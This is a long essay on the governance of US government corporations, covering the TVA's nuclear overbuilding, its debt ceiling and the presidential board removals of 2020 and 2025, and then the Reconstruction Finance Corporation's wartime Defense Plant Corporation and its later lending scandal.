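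Accident victims can also sue. In 2013 a TVA crew was raising a power line that had fallen into the Tennessee River when Gary Thacker's fishing boat hit it. The collision seriously injured Thacker and killed his passenger. The lower courts dismissed his suit because the federal government is generally immune from claims over its officials' discretionary decisions. In *Thacker v. TVA* (2019) a unanimous Supreme Court reversed them. Congress had provided in 1933 that the TVA could "sue and be sued", and the Court held that when the TVA acts like a power company, it can be sued like one. When it does something that only governments do, a suit can still proceed unless it would gravely interfere with that function.

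This gives the TVA much the same reason as a private utility to be careful around power lines, but it would have done little to restrain the reactor program. A customer who overpays for electricity because of an abandoned reactor has not suffered the kind of injury Thacker did, and a separate federal law limits liability for nuclear accidents.

### Whether a utility commission would have stopped the program

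Investor-owned utilities also overbuilt reactors, even though state commissions regulated them. American utilities canceled roughly half of the reactors they ordered, while the TVA abandoned ten of its 17. The Congressional Budget Office reported in *Nuclear Power's Role in Generating Electricity* (2008) that 75 American reactors begun between 1966 and 1977 cost an average of about three times their original estimates, excluding financing. Other utilities had made forecasts similar to the TVA's, and their commissions had mostly accepted them, so it seems unlikely that a commission would have stopped the TVA from starting its program.

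Oversight by a utility commission might well have ended the TVA's nuclear program sooner. A commission can refuse to let a utility charge customers for imprudent spending. Several did so in the 1980s, and shareholders lost billions of dollars. Public Service Company of New Hampshire went bankrupt in 1988 over the Seabrook reactor. Virginia Power canceled four of its eight planned reactors and began writing off $500 million in costs over 15 years. The TVA had no shareholders, and its directors could eventually charge everything to customers who could not easily leave. By 1995 it was the only American utility still building reactors.

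GAO compared the TVA with nine neighboring investor-owned utilities, whose financing costs averaged 16 percent of revenue. That was less than half of the TVA's share, even though GAO counted the neighbors' dividends as a financing cost. Construction that customers had not yet begun to pay for made up 3 percent of the neighbors' plant and equipment, compared with 47 percent of the TVA's. One of the nine, American Electric Power, had similar revenue and generating capacity to the TVA but about a quarter of the debt. The nine were the TVA's likely competitors, not a random sample, and did not include the utilities ruined by reactor projects. But several had built reactors themselves, so the comparison is fair evidence that outside regulation and private investors limited the financial damage.

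The TVA could also keep borrowing for reactors that produced nothing because its investors believed they could count on a federal rescue. Investors in the Washington Public Power Supply System, a group of public utilities in the Northwest, had no such assurance. The group also set its own rates and overbuilt, with five reactors under construction at once. In 1983 it defaulted on $2.25 billion in bonds, and it finished only one of the five reactors.

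### Clinch River and the debt ceiling in 2026

The TVA is again planning for rapid growth in demand, this time from data centers and factories. In August 2026 the TVA (2026) estimated that its region would need 11 to 32 gigawatts of new capacity by 2040, a wide range that reflects the uncertainty of the forecast. In June it had said that demand was already exceeding the main forecast in its draft plan (DiGangi, 2026, *TVA considers up to 26 GW of gas-fired generation*). *TVA board approves Korea Zinc power, Watts Bar application. See all votes* (Dassow, 2026) describes the board's planned $13 billion investment as one of the largest spending campaigns in the TVA's history.

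The TVA's nuclear plans now start smaller than in 1966, with one 300-megawatt reactor at Clinch River in Oak Ridge, Tennessee. In 2025, Utility Dive noted that the NRC's review of the construction permit application could last into 2028. The NRC has since set an 18-month target for such decisions. *US approves first small modular nuclear reactor construction permit* (Rowe, 2026) reports that the NRC approved the permit in September 2026, the first for a small modular reactor in the United States. The TVA still needs a separate license to operate the reactor. *TVA touts $1.7B data center deal under new large-load tariff* (DiGangi, 2026) reports that in November the TVA had "not yet decided" whether to build it. Waiting for the permit before deciding is an improvement on starting eight reactors in a falling market, as the TVA did before.

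The laws behind the checks that worked may also change. Patel (2026) reports in *Congress Approves Bipartisan Energy Permitting Bill, Sends Measure to Trump* that Congress sent the president an overhaul of federal permitting on December 2, 2026. A Senate text of permitting legislation, the *Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026), has sections on the timeline for endangered-species consultations and on the NRC's hearing procedures. Environmental groups still use the courts against the TVA. In *Years in the making, TVA's long-term energy plan misses the mark*, Barnes (2026) describes legal action by her organization, Appalachian Voices, over the TVA's coal and gas plants at Kingston and Cumberland.

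The TVA also wants Congress to raise its $30 billion debt ceiling. Its chief financial officer, Tom Rice, argues that the TVA could then pay for plants with its own low-interest bonds, which would cost customers less than financing from other companies (Dassow, 2026, *TVA meeting with members of Congress about raising $30B debt ceiling*). TVA's *Debt and Other Obligations* describes the ceiling as a limit on bonds. Rice's argument has merit because the TVA can stay under that limit by letting another company finance a plant and then buying the electricity, which may leave customers paying more for the same plant. Inflation has also cut the real value of the 1979 limit by more than three-quarters.

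Opponents of raising the TVA's debt limit mostly object to the timing and the lack of conditions. Shober, in *TVA Is Cash Rich, Still Wants Congress to Raise Its Debt Limit*, notes that the TVA ended fiscal 2026 owing $24 billion, $1 billion less than it had projected, and sees no reason to hurry an increase through a lame-duck Congress. Appalachian Voices, in *More guardrails for TVA before it gets to spend more money!* (2026), accepts that the limit is too low for the TVA's current needs but wants Congress to pass the TVA Transparency Act first. That bill, which the House debated in June 2025 (Congressional Record, 2025), would open the board's committee meetings to the public.

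Open meetings would help outsiders follow the board's decisions, but they would not let anyone refuse a bad project. A smaller increase in the TVA's borrowing ceiling would be a stronger check. If Congress allowed only enough borrowing for a few years of construction, the TVA would have to explain its costs to Congress before it could borrow more, as it did in 1966, 1970 and 1975. Congress did not stop the reactors on any of those occasions, but after 1979 the TVA no longer had to ask it to raise the ceiling.

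## TVA's nine-member board and the removals of 2020 and 2025

Three full-time directors ran the TVA from 1933 until Congress redesigned the board in a December 2004 law. The new board has nine part-time members, who hire a chief executive to manage the business. The reform made the TVA look more like an ordinary large company, but it kept the president's power to dismiss directors, which the *Morgan* ruling had upheld. Donald Trump dismissed two directors in 2020 and three more in 2025, and the 2025 dismissals left the board unable to act for about nine months.

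### The reform of 2004

Senator Bill Frist of Tennessee began pushing for a larger, part-time board in 1997, after the TVA raised its rates for the first time in a decade. Alabama Public Radio's *TVA Sees Changes in Board* (2004) reports that Congress approved the change in a $388 billion spending bill.

Under the U.S. Code's *Title 16—Conservation*, members serve five years instead of nine. At least seven must live in the TVA's service area, and every member needs management experience in a large organization. The members elect their own chairman, whom the president used to choose. They set electricity rates, approve the budget and appoint the chief executive, who serves "at the pleasure of the Board" and cannot have served on the board in the previous two years. The quorum rose from two members to five.

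The senators behind the reform mostly talked about management. The Senate Committee on Environment and Public Works' *Consider Pending Nominations* (2008) is the record of a February 2006 hearing on the first six new members. Frist told the committee the board now matched that of any other $7 billion company. Lamar Alexander, also of Tennessee, compared the old arrangement to having three governors or three mayors, which fairly describes the TVA under Arthur Morgan and David Lilienthal. Mitch McConnell complained that the TVA's Kentucky customers paid 30 percent more than their neighbors. The committee's chairman, James Inhofe, brought up cronyism and no-bid contracts at the TVA in the 1990s, though he conceded perhaps nobody had broken the law.

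A qualified board with a full-time chief executive is a sensible answer to these complaints, but the reform also gave each president more appointments. With nine seats and five-year terms, a president can expect to fill about seven seats in four years, compared with one or two of the three seats on the old board. In 2014 the White House nominated two people whose confirmation would have made the board entirely Democratic, according to the Chattanooga Times Free Press article *Alexander wants voice in TVA board appointments*.

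Congress did not give the new members for-cause protection. The section that creates the nine-member board has no removal rule, and the two removal clauses of 1933, one on removal by Congress and one on removal for political hiring, remain elsewhere in the TVA Act. In 2004 Congress specified who could dismiss the chief executive but did not change the rules for removing directors. This strongly suggests that Congress accepted the *Morgan* ruling. In 2020 the TVA agreed that its directors "serve at the pleasure of the President", according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump fires Tennessee Valley Authority board members over outsourcing controversy*.

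What did change is that the people a president can dismiss no longer run the TVA from day to day.

### The outsourcing dispute of 2020

In 2019 the board defied President Trump by voting to close two coal plants that he and Mitch McConnell had directly asked it to keep running. Jeff Lyash, the chief executive, told the Washington Examiner that the decision was about economics. Trump did not dismiss anyone at the time.

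Trump acted a year later, over a smaller matter. The TVA planned to outsource about a fifth of its information technology jobs, more than 200 in all, to three contractors headquartered abroad. U.S. Tech Workers, a group that wants limits on visas for skilled foreign workers, ran a television advertisement about the plan. The group's founder later told Trump that it was aimed at "just one person".

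On August 3, 2020, with several of the affected employees present, Trump announced that he was removing the chairman, James Thompson, and another director, Richard Howorth. Barack Obama had appointed Howorth, but Trump himself had chosen Thompson in 2018 (Moon, 2020, *In Abrupt Reversal, TVA Scraps Outsourcing Plans*). According to a White House transcript, Trump also threatened to remove more directors unless the TVA reversed its outsourcing decision. He told the board to replace Lyash, who he said earned $8 million a year, and to pay the next chief executive no more than $500,000. He correctly told the group that the board would decide on the chief executive and that he could only replace the board.

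Before the meeting ended, Trump received a note that Lyash was willing to change course. Three days later, after a meeting with the White House chief of staff, the TVA dropped the plan. It withdrew about 100 layoff notices. The interim chairman, John Ryder, called the restructuring process "faulty", according to the Chattanooga Times Free Press' *Under fire from Trump, TVA agrees to keep IT workers*. One of the dismissed directors worried about "micromanaging", the newspaper reported in *Trump says he delivered 'major victory' for TVA workers this week*.

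Trump did not get Lyash replaced or the chief executive's salary lowered. Lyash stayed until 2025, and *America's largest public utility just appointed a new CEO* (Mattise, 2025) puts his total compensation for the 2024 budget year at over $10.5 million. Managers could cancel the outsourcing quickly and cheaply to protect the remaining directors, but replacing Lyash would have taken a board vote, and Trump left office less than six months after the dismissals.

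### How the board lost its quorum

In Trump's second term the conflict began with the choice of Lyash's successor and went on for much longer.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| March 2025 | Tennessee's senators, Marsha Blackburn and Bill Hagerty, publish an article calling for new leadership at the TVA |
| Late March 2025 | Trump fires Michelle Moore, leaving five members |
| March 31, 2025 | The board promotes Don Moul, the chief operating officer, to chief executive |
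| April 1, 2025 | Trump fires the chairman, Joe Ritch, leaving four members and no quorum |
| June 2025 | Trump fires Beth Geer, leaving three members |
| July 14, 2025 | The White House tells the board to seek Moul's resignation, and the new chairman, Bill Renick, refuses |
| December 18, 2025 | The Senate confirms four Trump nominees |
| January 2026 | The four take office, bringing the board to seven |
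| February 11, 2026 | The board votes to keep two coal plants open |
| March 12, 2026 | Trump asks the board to cap pay at $500,000 |
| April 2026 | Moul gives notice, and Mike Skaggs becomes interim chief executive |
| November 12, 2026 | The board gives Skaggs the job permanently |
| December 3, 2026 | Trump nominates four people to the board |
| January 3, 2027 | Two members must leave, which would end the quorum unless the Senate acts |

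Blackburn and Hagerty, both Republicans, thought the TVA was moving too slowly on its small reactor at Clinch River. They wanted "an interim CEO trusted by the president" and then a permanent one from outside the TVA. The board instead promoted Moul, an insider, and Trump dismissed Ritch the next day. The timing strongly suggests that Moul's appointment contributed to the dismissal. Trump gave no reason for dismissing Moore or Geer.

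Ritch's term was due to end that May anyway, as Camacho (2025) notes in *Trump fires TVA chair, leaves utility without a quorum*. The statute would then have let him stay only until a successor took office or the session of Congress ended. Dismissing him in April had a large effect because the nine-member board needed five members for a quorum and already had three vacancies before Trump fired Moore. The two dismissals left it with four. When Roosevelt removed Morgan in 1938, the other two directors still formed a quorum and carried on.

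Without a quorum, the TVA could keep generating power and continue programs the board had already approved, but it could not make major new decisions. At a hearing of the Senate Committee on Environment and Public Works (2025) in October, Senator Shelley Moore Capito said the delayed work included planning new generating capacity, approving large power connections and adopting the TVA's long-term energy plan. The plan had been weeks from a vote when Trump dismissed Ritch. According to Barnes, the board adopted it in August 2026.

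Simon Mahan, who runs a renewable energy trade group, warned at the time that the dismissals could slow the expansion the senators wanted, according to WUNC's *TVA board lacks quorum after Trump fires 2 board members*. The Clinch River reactor was less affected. By June the TVA had submitted its construction permit application, WPLN News reported.

The lost quorum also left more power with the chief executive, Moul, who had been promoted against the senators' advice. WPLN News noted that the board had repeatedly let the chief executive make decisions on new gas plants, and those delegations did not need another vote.

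### The chairman's refusal

On July 14 the White House directed the board to request Moul's resignation. Renick refused the same day, in a letter to the president's personnel office that S&P Global (2025) quotes. He wrote that Moul had done nothing to suggest he was unfit, that his leadership followed the direction Trump had set, and that the White House had given "no substantive reason" to terminate him. He added that another change of chief executive would cause "additional chaos and unpredictability".

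Renick had some leverage because the board was so depleted. Only the board can dismiss a chief executive, and its three remaining members were too few to hold a valid vote, so they could only have asked Moul to leave. If Trump had dismissed Renick for refusing, the board would have had two members and still been unable to remove Moul. Renick was still chairman in January.

Unions and environmental groups suspected that the administration wanted a chief executive who would help sell the TVA. More than 40 people spoke at a listening session on August 20, many of them against privatization. Trump's nominees later told the Senate they did not support it, as RTO Insider's *Trump's TVA Nominees Reject Privatization* reports. The board has done nothing since to suggest that a sale is close.

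### The new majority and the coal vote

Trump first named replacements in July 2025, after all three dismissals, and the Senate confirmed four of them in December. Senators Blackburn and Hagerty welcomed the first nominees as "a strong departure from the Biden-era TVA board" in a statement from Blackburn's office, *Senators Blackburn and Hagerty Praise President Trump's TVA Nominees* (2025). One of the four confirmed members had spent 15 years on Florida's utility commission, and two had served on the boards of city utilities in the valley, according to T&D World's *TVA Appoints Four New Members to its Board of Directors* (2026). The four were a majority of the seven members then in office.

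On February 11, at its first meeting with a quorum in nearly a year, the board voted to keep the Kingston and Cumberland coal plants open. An earlier board had decided to retire both by 2028 and replace them with gas. The TVA will now run the coal units as well as the new gas plants. Members also struck references to renewable energy and diversity policies from the TVA's plans and approved supplying power to a Memphis data center owned by Elon Musk's company xAI, according to WUOT's *After Trump's shakeup, TVA board votes to keep coal burning*.

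The vote to keep the coal plants contrasts sharply with 2019, but Trump's appointees may not be the only explanation. The vote was unanimous, so it included the three members who had been there before them. Moul had already suggested delaying the retirements in June 2025. Demand for electricity was also rising quickly, and Utility Dive reported that coal had supplied 14 percent of the region's power at the peak of a winter storm that January. Trey Bussey of the Southern Environmental Law Center replied that the plants were unreliable, since Cumberland had failed in extreme cold and taken 2,500 megawatts off the system. A board that no president had touched might have voted the same way on this evidence. The three longer-serving members might also have been influenced by seeing three colleagues lose their seats. Nobody outside the board can tell which it was, and that is a real drawback of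 dismissing directors without giving reasons.

The removal of the renewable energy and diversity language is better evidence of a change in direction, because growing demand does not explain it. The tone of the meeting is also better evidence. Tom Rice, the chief financial officer, began his recommendation by thanking Trump, "without whom we would not be in the position today" to keep the coal plants. At a White House event the same day, Trump praised the decision but called the TVA's direction "very stupid, very bad" and complained again about the chief executive's pay.

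### Pay and the chief executive

A month later Trump returned to his $500,000 pay limit. The White House memorandum *Promoting Fiscal Responsibility in Compensation Practices at the Tennessee Valley Authority* (2026) directs the board to adopt the cap for all employees, but only "as appropriate and if consistent with its annual survey". The qualification was necessary because the TVA Act leaves pay to the board and requires it to survey pay at private utilities as well as in government. Trump told the board to give more weight to government salaries.

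*Trump asks TVA to cut CEO's salary by over 90%* (Camacho, 2026) reports that Moul's base salary was $1.2 million and that he had earned another $4.5 million in incentives the year before. About three weeks after the memorandum, he told the board that he would resign. The proposed pay cut is a plausible reason, though he may have had others. The cap would also have reduced the pay of more than 200 other employees. *Why this TVA chief exec could be more challenging to replace* (Camacho, 2026) quotes Craig Shirley, a conservative political consultant, who argued that the cap would do lasting damage because the TVA competes with large, profitable utilities and not with other government agencies.

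The board complied only in part. Energy Central reported at the end of May that the TVA had cut 15 executive positions, halted a retirement plan and frozen executive pay for the rest of the fiscal year, saving more than $153 million. But it did not appear eager to set a cap and planned to keep using market medians as a guide. The board replaced Moul with an insider, Skaggs, who had worked at the TVA for more than 25 years and had been its chief operating officer from 2018 to 2021. In November the board made him permanent chief executive and made president a separate post, which went to Rice.

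Having the board hire the chief executive gives the TVA some protection from the president, but it protects the executive's job better than the TVA's policies. Lyash kept his job for more than four years after Trump said he was "gone", yet he gave up the outsourcing plan in three days. Moul survived the demand for his resignation while the board had no quorum, and Renick defended him partly by pointing out that he was already doing what Trump wanted. Once the board had a new majority and Moul's pay was in question, Moul left within three months.

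### The quorum in January 2027

The board may soon lose its quorum again, this time without any dismissals. It had six members in November 2026, but the terms of two, Arthur Graham and Bobby Klein, had ended in May, and the law lets them stay only until the session of Congress ends. WIVK's *TVA Board Faces Potential Quorum Crisis as Two Members Near Departure* (2026) reports that both must leave by January 3, which would leave four members.

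Graham, one of the four members who joined in January 2026, filled a seat whose term had about four months left, so he needed a new nomination almost immediately. Trump has nominated him again and has chosen Lee Beaman for Klein's seat, but by early November the Senate committee had not scheduled hearings for either. On December 3 Trump nominated four more people. One of them, the Chattanooga lawyer Nelwyn Inman, is nominated for both the remainder of a term ending in May and the full term after it, so she should not need a second nomination as Graham did, according to the Chattanooga Times Free Press' *Chattanooga lawyer nominated to TVA board* (2026). The Senate needs to confirm only Graham or one new member to preserve the quorum. If it confirms nobody, the board, which Trump has largely chosen, will be unable to make major decisions during the TVA's largest building program in decades.

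### Whether a president should steer the TVA

Trump argued in the pay memorandum that the TVA owes the public the same restraint as other agencies because it is a wholly owned agency of the United States. In 2020 he said more broadly that the TVA had "basically, nobody watching over them" and that "the board isn't watching" either.

The argument for letting presidents remove TVA directors has considerable merit because no state commission oversees the utility. WPLN News describes the board as the TVA's main regulator and found that it had not challenged the utility's major decisions in recent years. At the 2020 meeting, the president of the employees' union said TVA officials had told her that only a stop order from the president would halt the outsourcing. Voters can vote out a president who appoints bad directors, though they cannot remove the directors themselves. If a president in the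 1970s had dismissed the directors who kept starting reactors while demand was falling, he might have saved TVA customers billions of dollars.

A president can also steer the board by filling seats as they open. In early 2025 three seats were vacant, Ritch's term was about to end and Klein's would end a year later. With the Senate's cooperation, Trump could have filled five of the nine seats by mid-2026 without firing anyone. The dismissals gave him a majority a few months sooner but left the board unable to approve a new power plant for about nine months.

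Elections are also a weak check on how a president treats the TVA, which serves about 10 million people, a small share of the national electorate. A president could raise their bills to please voters elsewhere and lose little support, especially in states he expects to win anyway.

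## The Reconstruction Finance Corporation and the Defense Plant Corporation

Congress wrote the TVA's charter itself and gave the corporation one river valley to work in. But in June 1940, days after German troops entered Paris, Congress let an existing government corporation, the Reconstruction Finance Corporation (RFC), create more corporations for national defense without a new law for each one. The most important of them, the Defense Plant Corporation, owned 10 to 12 percent of American industrial capacity by the end of the war.

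### A lender that could create corporations

Congress created the RFC in January 1932 to lend to banks, railroads and agriculture during the Depression. Herbert Hoover, who had proposed it, expected it to close after two years. Instead it lent about $40 billion over two decades, according to American Affairs' *When the Government Owned Factories*. The law required the RFC to have "reasonable assurance" that a borrower would repay. Jesse Jones, a Texas real estate developer, joined its first board and soon ran it. In 1939 he became Federal Loan Administrator, which put him above the RFC's directors, and in 1940 he became secretary of commerce as well.

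The act of June 25, 1940, amended the RFC's charter to let it create corporations when Jones requested them and the president approved. These corporations could stockpile raw materials, build arms factories and lease them to private companies. If the president found it necessary, they could also make the arms themselves. Senator Robert Taft of Ohio objected that a corporation of this kind "will be gone forever from the care of Congress". He had a point, since the act did not limit how many corporations the RFC could create.

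Within about two months the RFC had set up its four main wartime subsidiaries.

| Subsidiary | Created | Main work |
|---|---|---|
| Rubber Reserve Company | June 28, 1940 | Stockpiled crude rubber and later sponsored synthetic rubber plants |
| Metals Reserve Company | June 28, 1940 | Stockpiled tin, manganese, tungsten and other metals |
| Defense Plant Corporation | August 22, 1940 | Paid for factories and leased them to manufacturers |
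| Defense Supplies Corporation | August 29, 1940 | Bought other materials, such as wool and nitrates, and lent money for aviation gasoline refineries |

The subsidiaries were separate legal persons but had little independence from the RFC, whose five directors sat on every board and which employed most of their staff. They existed because the 1940 act gave the power to build factories to the new corporations and not to the RFC itself. A March 1941 memorandum, which LaMountain (1995) reprints in *Documents 101 through 168 To Accompany Summary Report in re Leasing Arrangements*, describes one result that it concedes might look like "a silly set-up". A company with a $1.5 million contract to build a plant for the Defense Plant Corporation needed working capital, so the RFC lent it $1.2 million, and the company pledged as security the money that the RFC's own subsidiary owed it.

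The RFC funded the program by borrowing, so a factory did not have to wait for an appropriation. The armed services came to Jones for this reason. "The armed services cannot spend money without an appropriation, and that takes time," he told the *New York Times* in January 1942, in an interview quoted in American System Now's *Creating New Industries from Scratch*.

### How a lease worked

In May 1940 Roosevelt called for the capacity to build 50,000 planes a year. American companies had built about 30,000 in the whole history of aviation, and they worried that the orders would stop before new factories had paid for themselves. The RFC first offered to lend the aircraft manufacturer Curtiss-Wright the full cost of an engine plant at 3 percent interest. The company would repay $800 for each engine out of the price the military paid, and it would keep the plant. Clifford Durr, an RFC lawyer,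 complained that the company would risk nothing and end up with a factory. Curtiss-Wright turned the loan down anyway, partly because the repayments would have inflated its profits on paper, and the law capped profits.

Durr thought the government should own any factories it paid for. The Defense Plant Corporation applied this idea through a standard lease. The War Department, the Navy or another agency would ask the corporation to finance capacity that a supplier needed, and the corporation's lawyers would draw up a contract, often within a day. The manufacturer then built and equipped the factory as the corporation's agent, while the corporation paid the bills and took title. When the factory was ready, the manufacturer ran it for a fixed period, with an option to buy. If it did not buy, title usually passed to the War or Navy Department.

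The first lease, in September 1940, covered machinery for the Packard Motor Car Company to make 800 Rolls-Royce aircraft engines a month. White (1949) gives the terms in *Financing Industrial Expansion for War*. Britain was to receive two thirds of the engines and put up $16 million, and the Defense Plant Corporation put up the other $8 million. Packard would pay the corporation $1,500 in rent for every engine delivered to the United States. At full production of about 267 such engines a month, the rent would come to $400,000 a month and cover the $8 million in 20 months. Packard could add the rent to the price of each engine, so the military would ultimately pay it as the engines arrived, but Packard could order the machinery at once.

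Packard's option let it buy all of the machinery or none of it, at the higher of two prices. Both started from the original cost plus 4 percent interest a year. One then subtracted 10 percent a year for depreciation, and the other subtracted the rent Packard had paid. After three years the first formula would give about $6.6 million. Packard would have to pay at least that much to buy the machinery then, even if its rent had already repaid the whole cost, whereas Curtiss-Wright could have got its plant for nothing.

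Rent was often lower under later leases. By the end of 1944 the corporation was leasing 247 plants, which had cost $3.1 billion, for $1 a year each. Their operators could not charge the government for the use of the plants. The corporation had collected $422 million in rent on its other projects, which were worth $4.9 billion.

The military usually promised to repay the corporation. In about 70 percent of cases, the sponsoring agency paid a fixed share of the cost immediately and agreed to pay the rest if Congress appropriated the money (Henderson 1946, *Construction Activities of the Reconstruction Finance Corporation*). These "take-out agreements" let an agency start a factory before Congress had appropriated most of the money for it. At the end of 1945, agencies still owed about $2 billion under them.

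This was fast, but it left nobody with a strong reason to question a project. The military decided what it needed and spent mostly the RFC's money, and the corporation accepted the military's judgment. Donald Nelson, the chairman of the War Production Board, wrote to Jones during the war that his board had no staff qualified to judge cost overruns and that the corporation should deal with them. The corporation's postwar auditors found that it had shown "excessive disregard of cost".

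### What the corporation built

The Defense Plant Corporation authorized almost $9 billion for construction and equipment between August 1940 and the end of 1945 and signed nearly 2,300 deals. With the RFC's other lending, the total came to nearly $10 billion, about half of what the federal government authorized for industrial expansion. One of the corporation's most expensive projects was the $176 million Dodge-Chicago plant, which made engines for B-29 bombers in 19 buildings covering about 145 acres, according to PBS's *Brother, Can You Spare A Billion?*.

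The table's figures for the corporation's share of national production come from American Affairs. Jones announced the project counts in January 1945. He is also the source for the costs, except for aircraft, where the table uses Henderson's figure for the amount authorized through 1945.

| Industry | Projects | Cost | Share of US production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft and engines | 574 | $3.2 billion | 71% |
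| Aluminum | 97 | $812 million | 58% |
| Synthetic rubber | 57 | $715 million | 96% |
| Magnesium | 52 | $453 million | 90% |

The corporation also promised to buy machine tools to encourage their makers to expand. The makers were reluctant because the government had canceled their orders after the First World War. The corporation placed advance orders for about $2 billion of tools and canceled each one when the toolmaker found another buyer. By the end of 1944 it had needed to buy less than $5 million of tools itself. The guarantee cost so little because wartime demand was high, and it would have cost far more if that demand had collapsed.

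Synthetic rubber was a harder problem because the United States had almost no industry to expand. The country made only about 8,000 tons in 1941, and early in 1942 Japan captured most of the Southeast Asian plantations that supplied Americans with natural rubber. The Rubber Reserve Company sponsored the new plants and the Defense Plant Corporation built them, 51 in all, for about $700 million. Private companies ran them for the government's account. Production reached about 230,000 tons in 1943 and more than 800,000 in 1945. The program needed the companies' chemists and engineers, but a private company would probably have had little reason to build a plant whose product might be worthless once Asian rubber returned.

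### Jones's power over the corporations

At first the Defense Plant Corporation's staff made most of its deals, on standard terms. In December 1940 Jones began to take over the large ones. In June 1941 the staff had an agreement ready with Reynolds Metals, a newcomer to aluminum smelting. Jones set it aside and spent a week negotiating with the chairman of Alcoa, which had made all the country's raw aluminum and was fighting a federal antitrust case.

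Under the terms Jones brought back, Alcoa would build all 600 million pounds of planned new capacity at public expense, and Reynolds would operate only a sixth of it. Alcoa would also get 15 percent of the profits from the government's aluminum plants, while the Defense Plant Corporation would cover any losses. Durr wrote a long memorandum against the deal. He resigned in October after Jones gave Bethlehem Steel unusually generous terms too.

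Less than 10 percent of the new aluminum capacity was ready when Japan attacked Pearl Harbor, and American Affairs blames Jones's bargaining for the delay. This is probably too harsh, because smelters take time to build, officials had failed to foresee the shortage, and much of the story comes from Durr, who had lost the argument. But the corporation's separate status and its own board did not stop Jones from making its biggest decisions himself.

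Jones and Vice President Henry Wallace fought over foreign purchases. In April 1942 Roosevelt gave Wallace's Board of Economic Warfare control over buying strategic materials abroad, but the RFC's subsidiaries still held the money. In the summer of 1943 Wallace publicly accused Jones of obstruction. "We are helpless when Jesse Jones, as our banker, refuses to sign checks," he said, as Time's *The Administration* reported. As one example, he said the war agencies had wanted 3,000 tons of beryl ore, and that Jones had contracted for 300 tons in almost two years, while the board had contracted for 4,118 in the next nine months.

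Jones replied that he had bought materials as fast as the war agencies wanted them, and that less than 5 percent of the foreign materials the RFC had paid for came from the board's programs. Both men could have been right, because Wallace counted contracts and Jones counted materials already paid for.

On July 15, 1943, Roosevelt took foreign economic matters away from both Wallace and Jones without trying to find out who was telling the truth. He told them there was "not sufficient time to investigate" (Roosevelt 1943, *Letter to Henry A. Wallace and Jesse H. Jones on Economic Warfare*). By executive order he abolished Wallace's board and gave its work, along with the RFC subsidiaries that dealt with foreign trade, to a new office under Leo Crowley, as Papers Past's *Sweeping Reorganisation* reports. Some of these corporations returned to the RFC only in September 1945, under an order reproduced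 in the Truman Library's *Redistribution of Foreign Economic Functions and Functions with Respect to Surplus Property*. In wartime, Roosevelt could put a corporation under a different boss without dismissing any of its directors.

Congress let Jones run the RFC with little supervision for years and restrained his office only when Wallace, whom it distrusted, was about to inherit it. In January 1945 Roosevelt asked Jones to give up the Commerce Department, which then included the RFC, so that Wallace could have it. Many senators did not want Wallace to control the RFC's money. Before the Senate confirmed him, Congress passed the act of February 24, 1945, which took the loan agencies out of the department and barred the president from moving their functions again without its consent. The act also ordered GAO to audit every government corporation, and in December Congress added budget controls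 in the *Government Corporation Control Act* (1945).

The auditors found that the Defense Plant Corporation had never worked out how much it had invested in each plant. Its records were so poor that it could not be sure it had got back every plant it had paid for.

### Who got the plants

In January 1943 Robert Patterson, the under secretary of war, wrote that War Department policy did not let manufacturers take over government-funded plants for free. Those with options to buy would have to pay the plant's cost less normal depreciation. According to another 1943 letter in the RFC's files, the options were worth very little to the companies. This was a sensible forecast, since a factory designed for bombers would not be worth its depreciated cost once the bomber orders stopped.

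The Defense Plant Corporation began looking for buyers before the war ended. Time's *For Sale* reports that it was negotiating over more than 70 plants and had issued brochures on 125 others. Waiting to sell could reduce a plant's value, because workers moved away, but the military might suddenly need the plant again. In July 1945 Congress merged the corporation into the RFC, which passed most of the plants to the War Assets Administration, the government's agency for selling surplus property. White calculates that by September 1947 the agency had received industrial property valued at about $4.6 billion and had sold $1.6 billion of it. The RFC had earlier sold another $500 million worth.

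These figures are valuations, and buyers often paid much less. The Geneva steel mill in Utah had cost about $200 million, and U.S. Steel, which had run it during the war, bought it for $47.5 million in 1946. A company that already operated a plant had an advantage over rival buyers because it knew the plant's condition and had the staff to run it. Assets with an obvious peacetime use sold for a larger share of their cost. The Big Inch and Little Big Inch pipelines, which had carried oil from Texas to the East Coast, sold for about $143 million in 1947, close to their cost, to a company that used them for natural gas.

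Public ownership also gave the government a say in who would compete after the war. It sold or leased most of its aluminum plants to Reynolds and the industrialist Henry Kaiser, which ended the monopoly that Jones's contract might have extended. If the government had financed the plants with loans like the one Curtiss-Wright refused, the wartime operators would have owned them, and the government could not have chosen who got them after the war.

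The government kept the synthetic rubber plants for another decade. In 1953 Congress set up a commission to sell them, and the U.S. Code section *Payment of costs of disposal from operating income* charged the cost of the sale to the program's earnings. Rubber, oil and chemical companies bought most of the plants in 1955.

### The lending scandal and the end of the RFC

After the war the RFC went back to lending to businesses. In 1947 its five directors took charge for the first time since 1939, because they no longer answered to a Federal Loan Administrator. In 1950 President Truman tried to move the RFC into the Commerce Department through *Reorganization Plan No. 24 of 1950*, but the Senate rejected the plan. By then a Senate subcommittee under J. William Fulbright of Arkansas was investigating the RFC's loans.

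The Senate Committee on Banking and Currency's *Study of Reconstruction Finance Corporation* (1951) found that directors had repeatedly approved loans against the advice of their most experienced examiners. In one case, a steel company got $6.3 million in loans over the objections of every examiner and reviewer except one, whom the RFC had brought in as a substitute. A month after the second loan, he took a $15,000-a-year job with the law firm that represented the company. In another case, an oil company's lawyer testified that Merl Young, a former RFC examiner, had offered to use his influence for $85,000. The company declined and still got its $10.1 million loan, so it may not have needed his help.

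Fulbright's subcommittee blamed the five-member board. It argued that each director could pass responsibility to the others, and that a president would choose a single governor more carefully. It added that the RFC had worked well when Jones and his successors stood above the directors. The Alcoa contract is an exception. The subcommittee's report also contains evidence for another explanation, White House influence. Two directors and a former chairman said that Donald Dawson, Truman's personnel adviser, had influence over one of their colleagues, and one of the two directors admitted that he had not resisted Dawson either. A single governor whom the president could dismiss might have found it even harder to refuse a White House aide.

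Truman adopted the idea of a single head two weeks after the report. In his message to Congress (Truman Library, 1951), he proposed replacing the directors with one administrator and having a board of officials, including the secretaries of the treasury and commerce, set general lending policy. At least five RFC employees would review any application that raised a borrower's total above $100,000, and if the administrator overruled them, he had to put his reasons in the files. This was the best part of the plan, because investigators had struggled to discover why the old board made some of its loans. The plan took effect in May 1951, and Truman chose Stuart Symington, an experienced businessman and official, as administrator.

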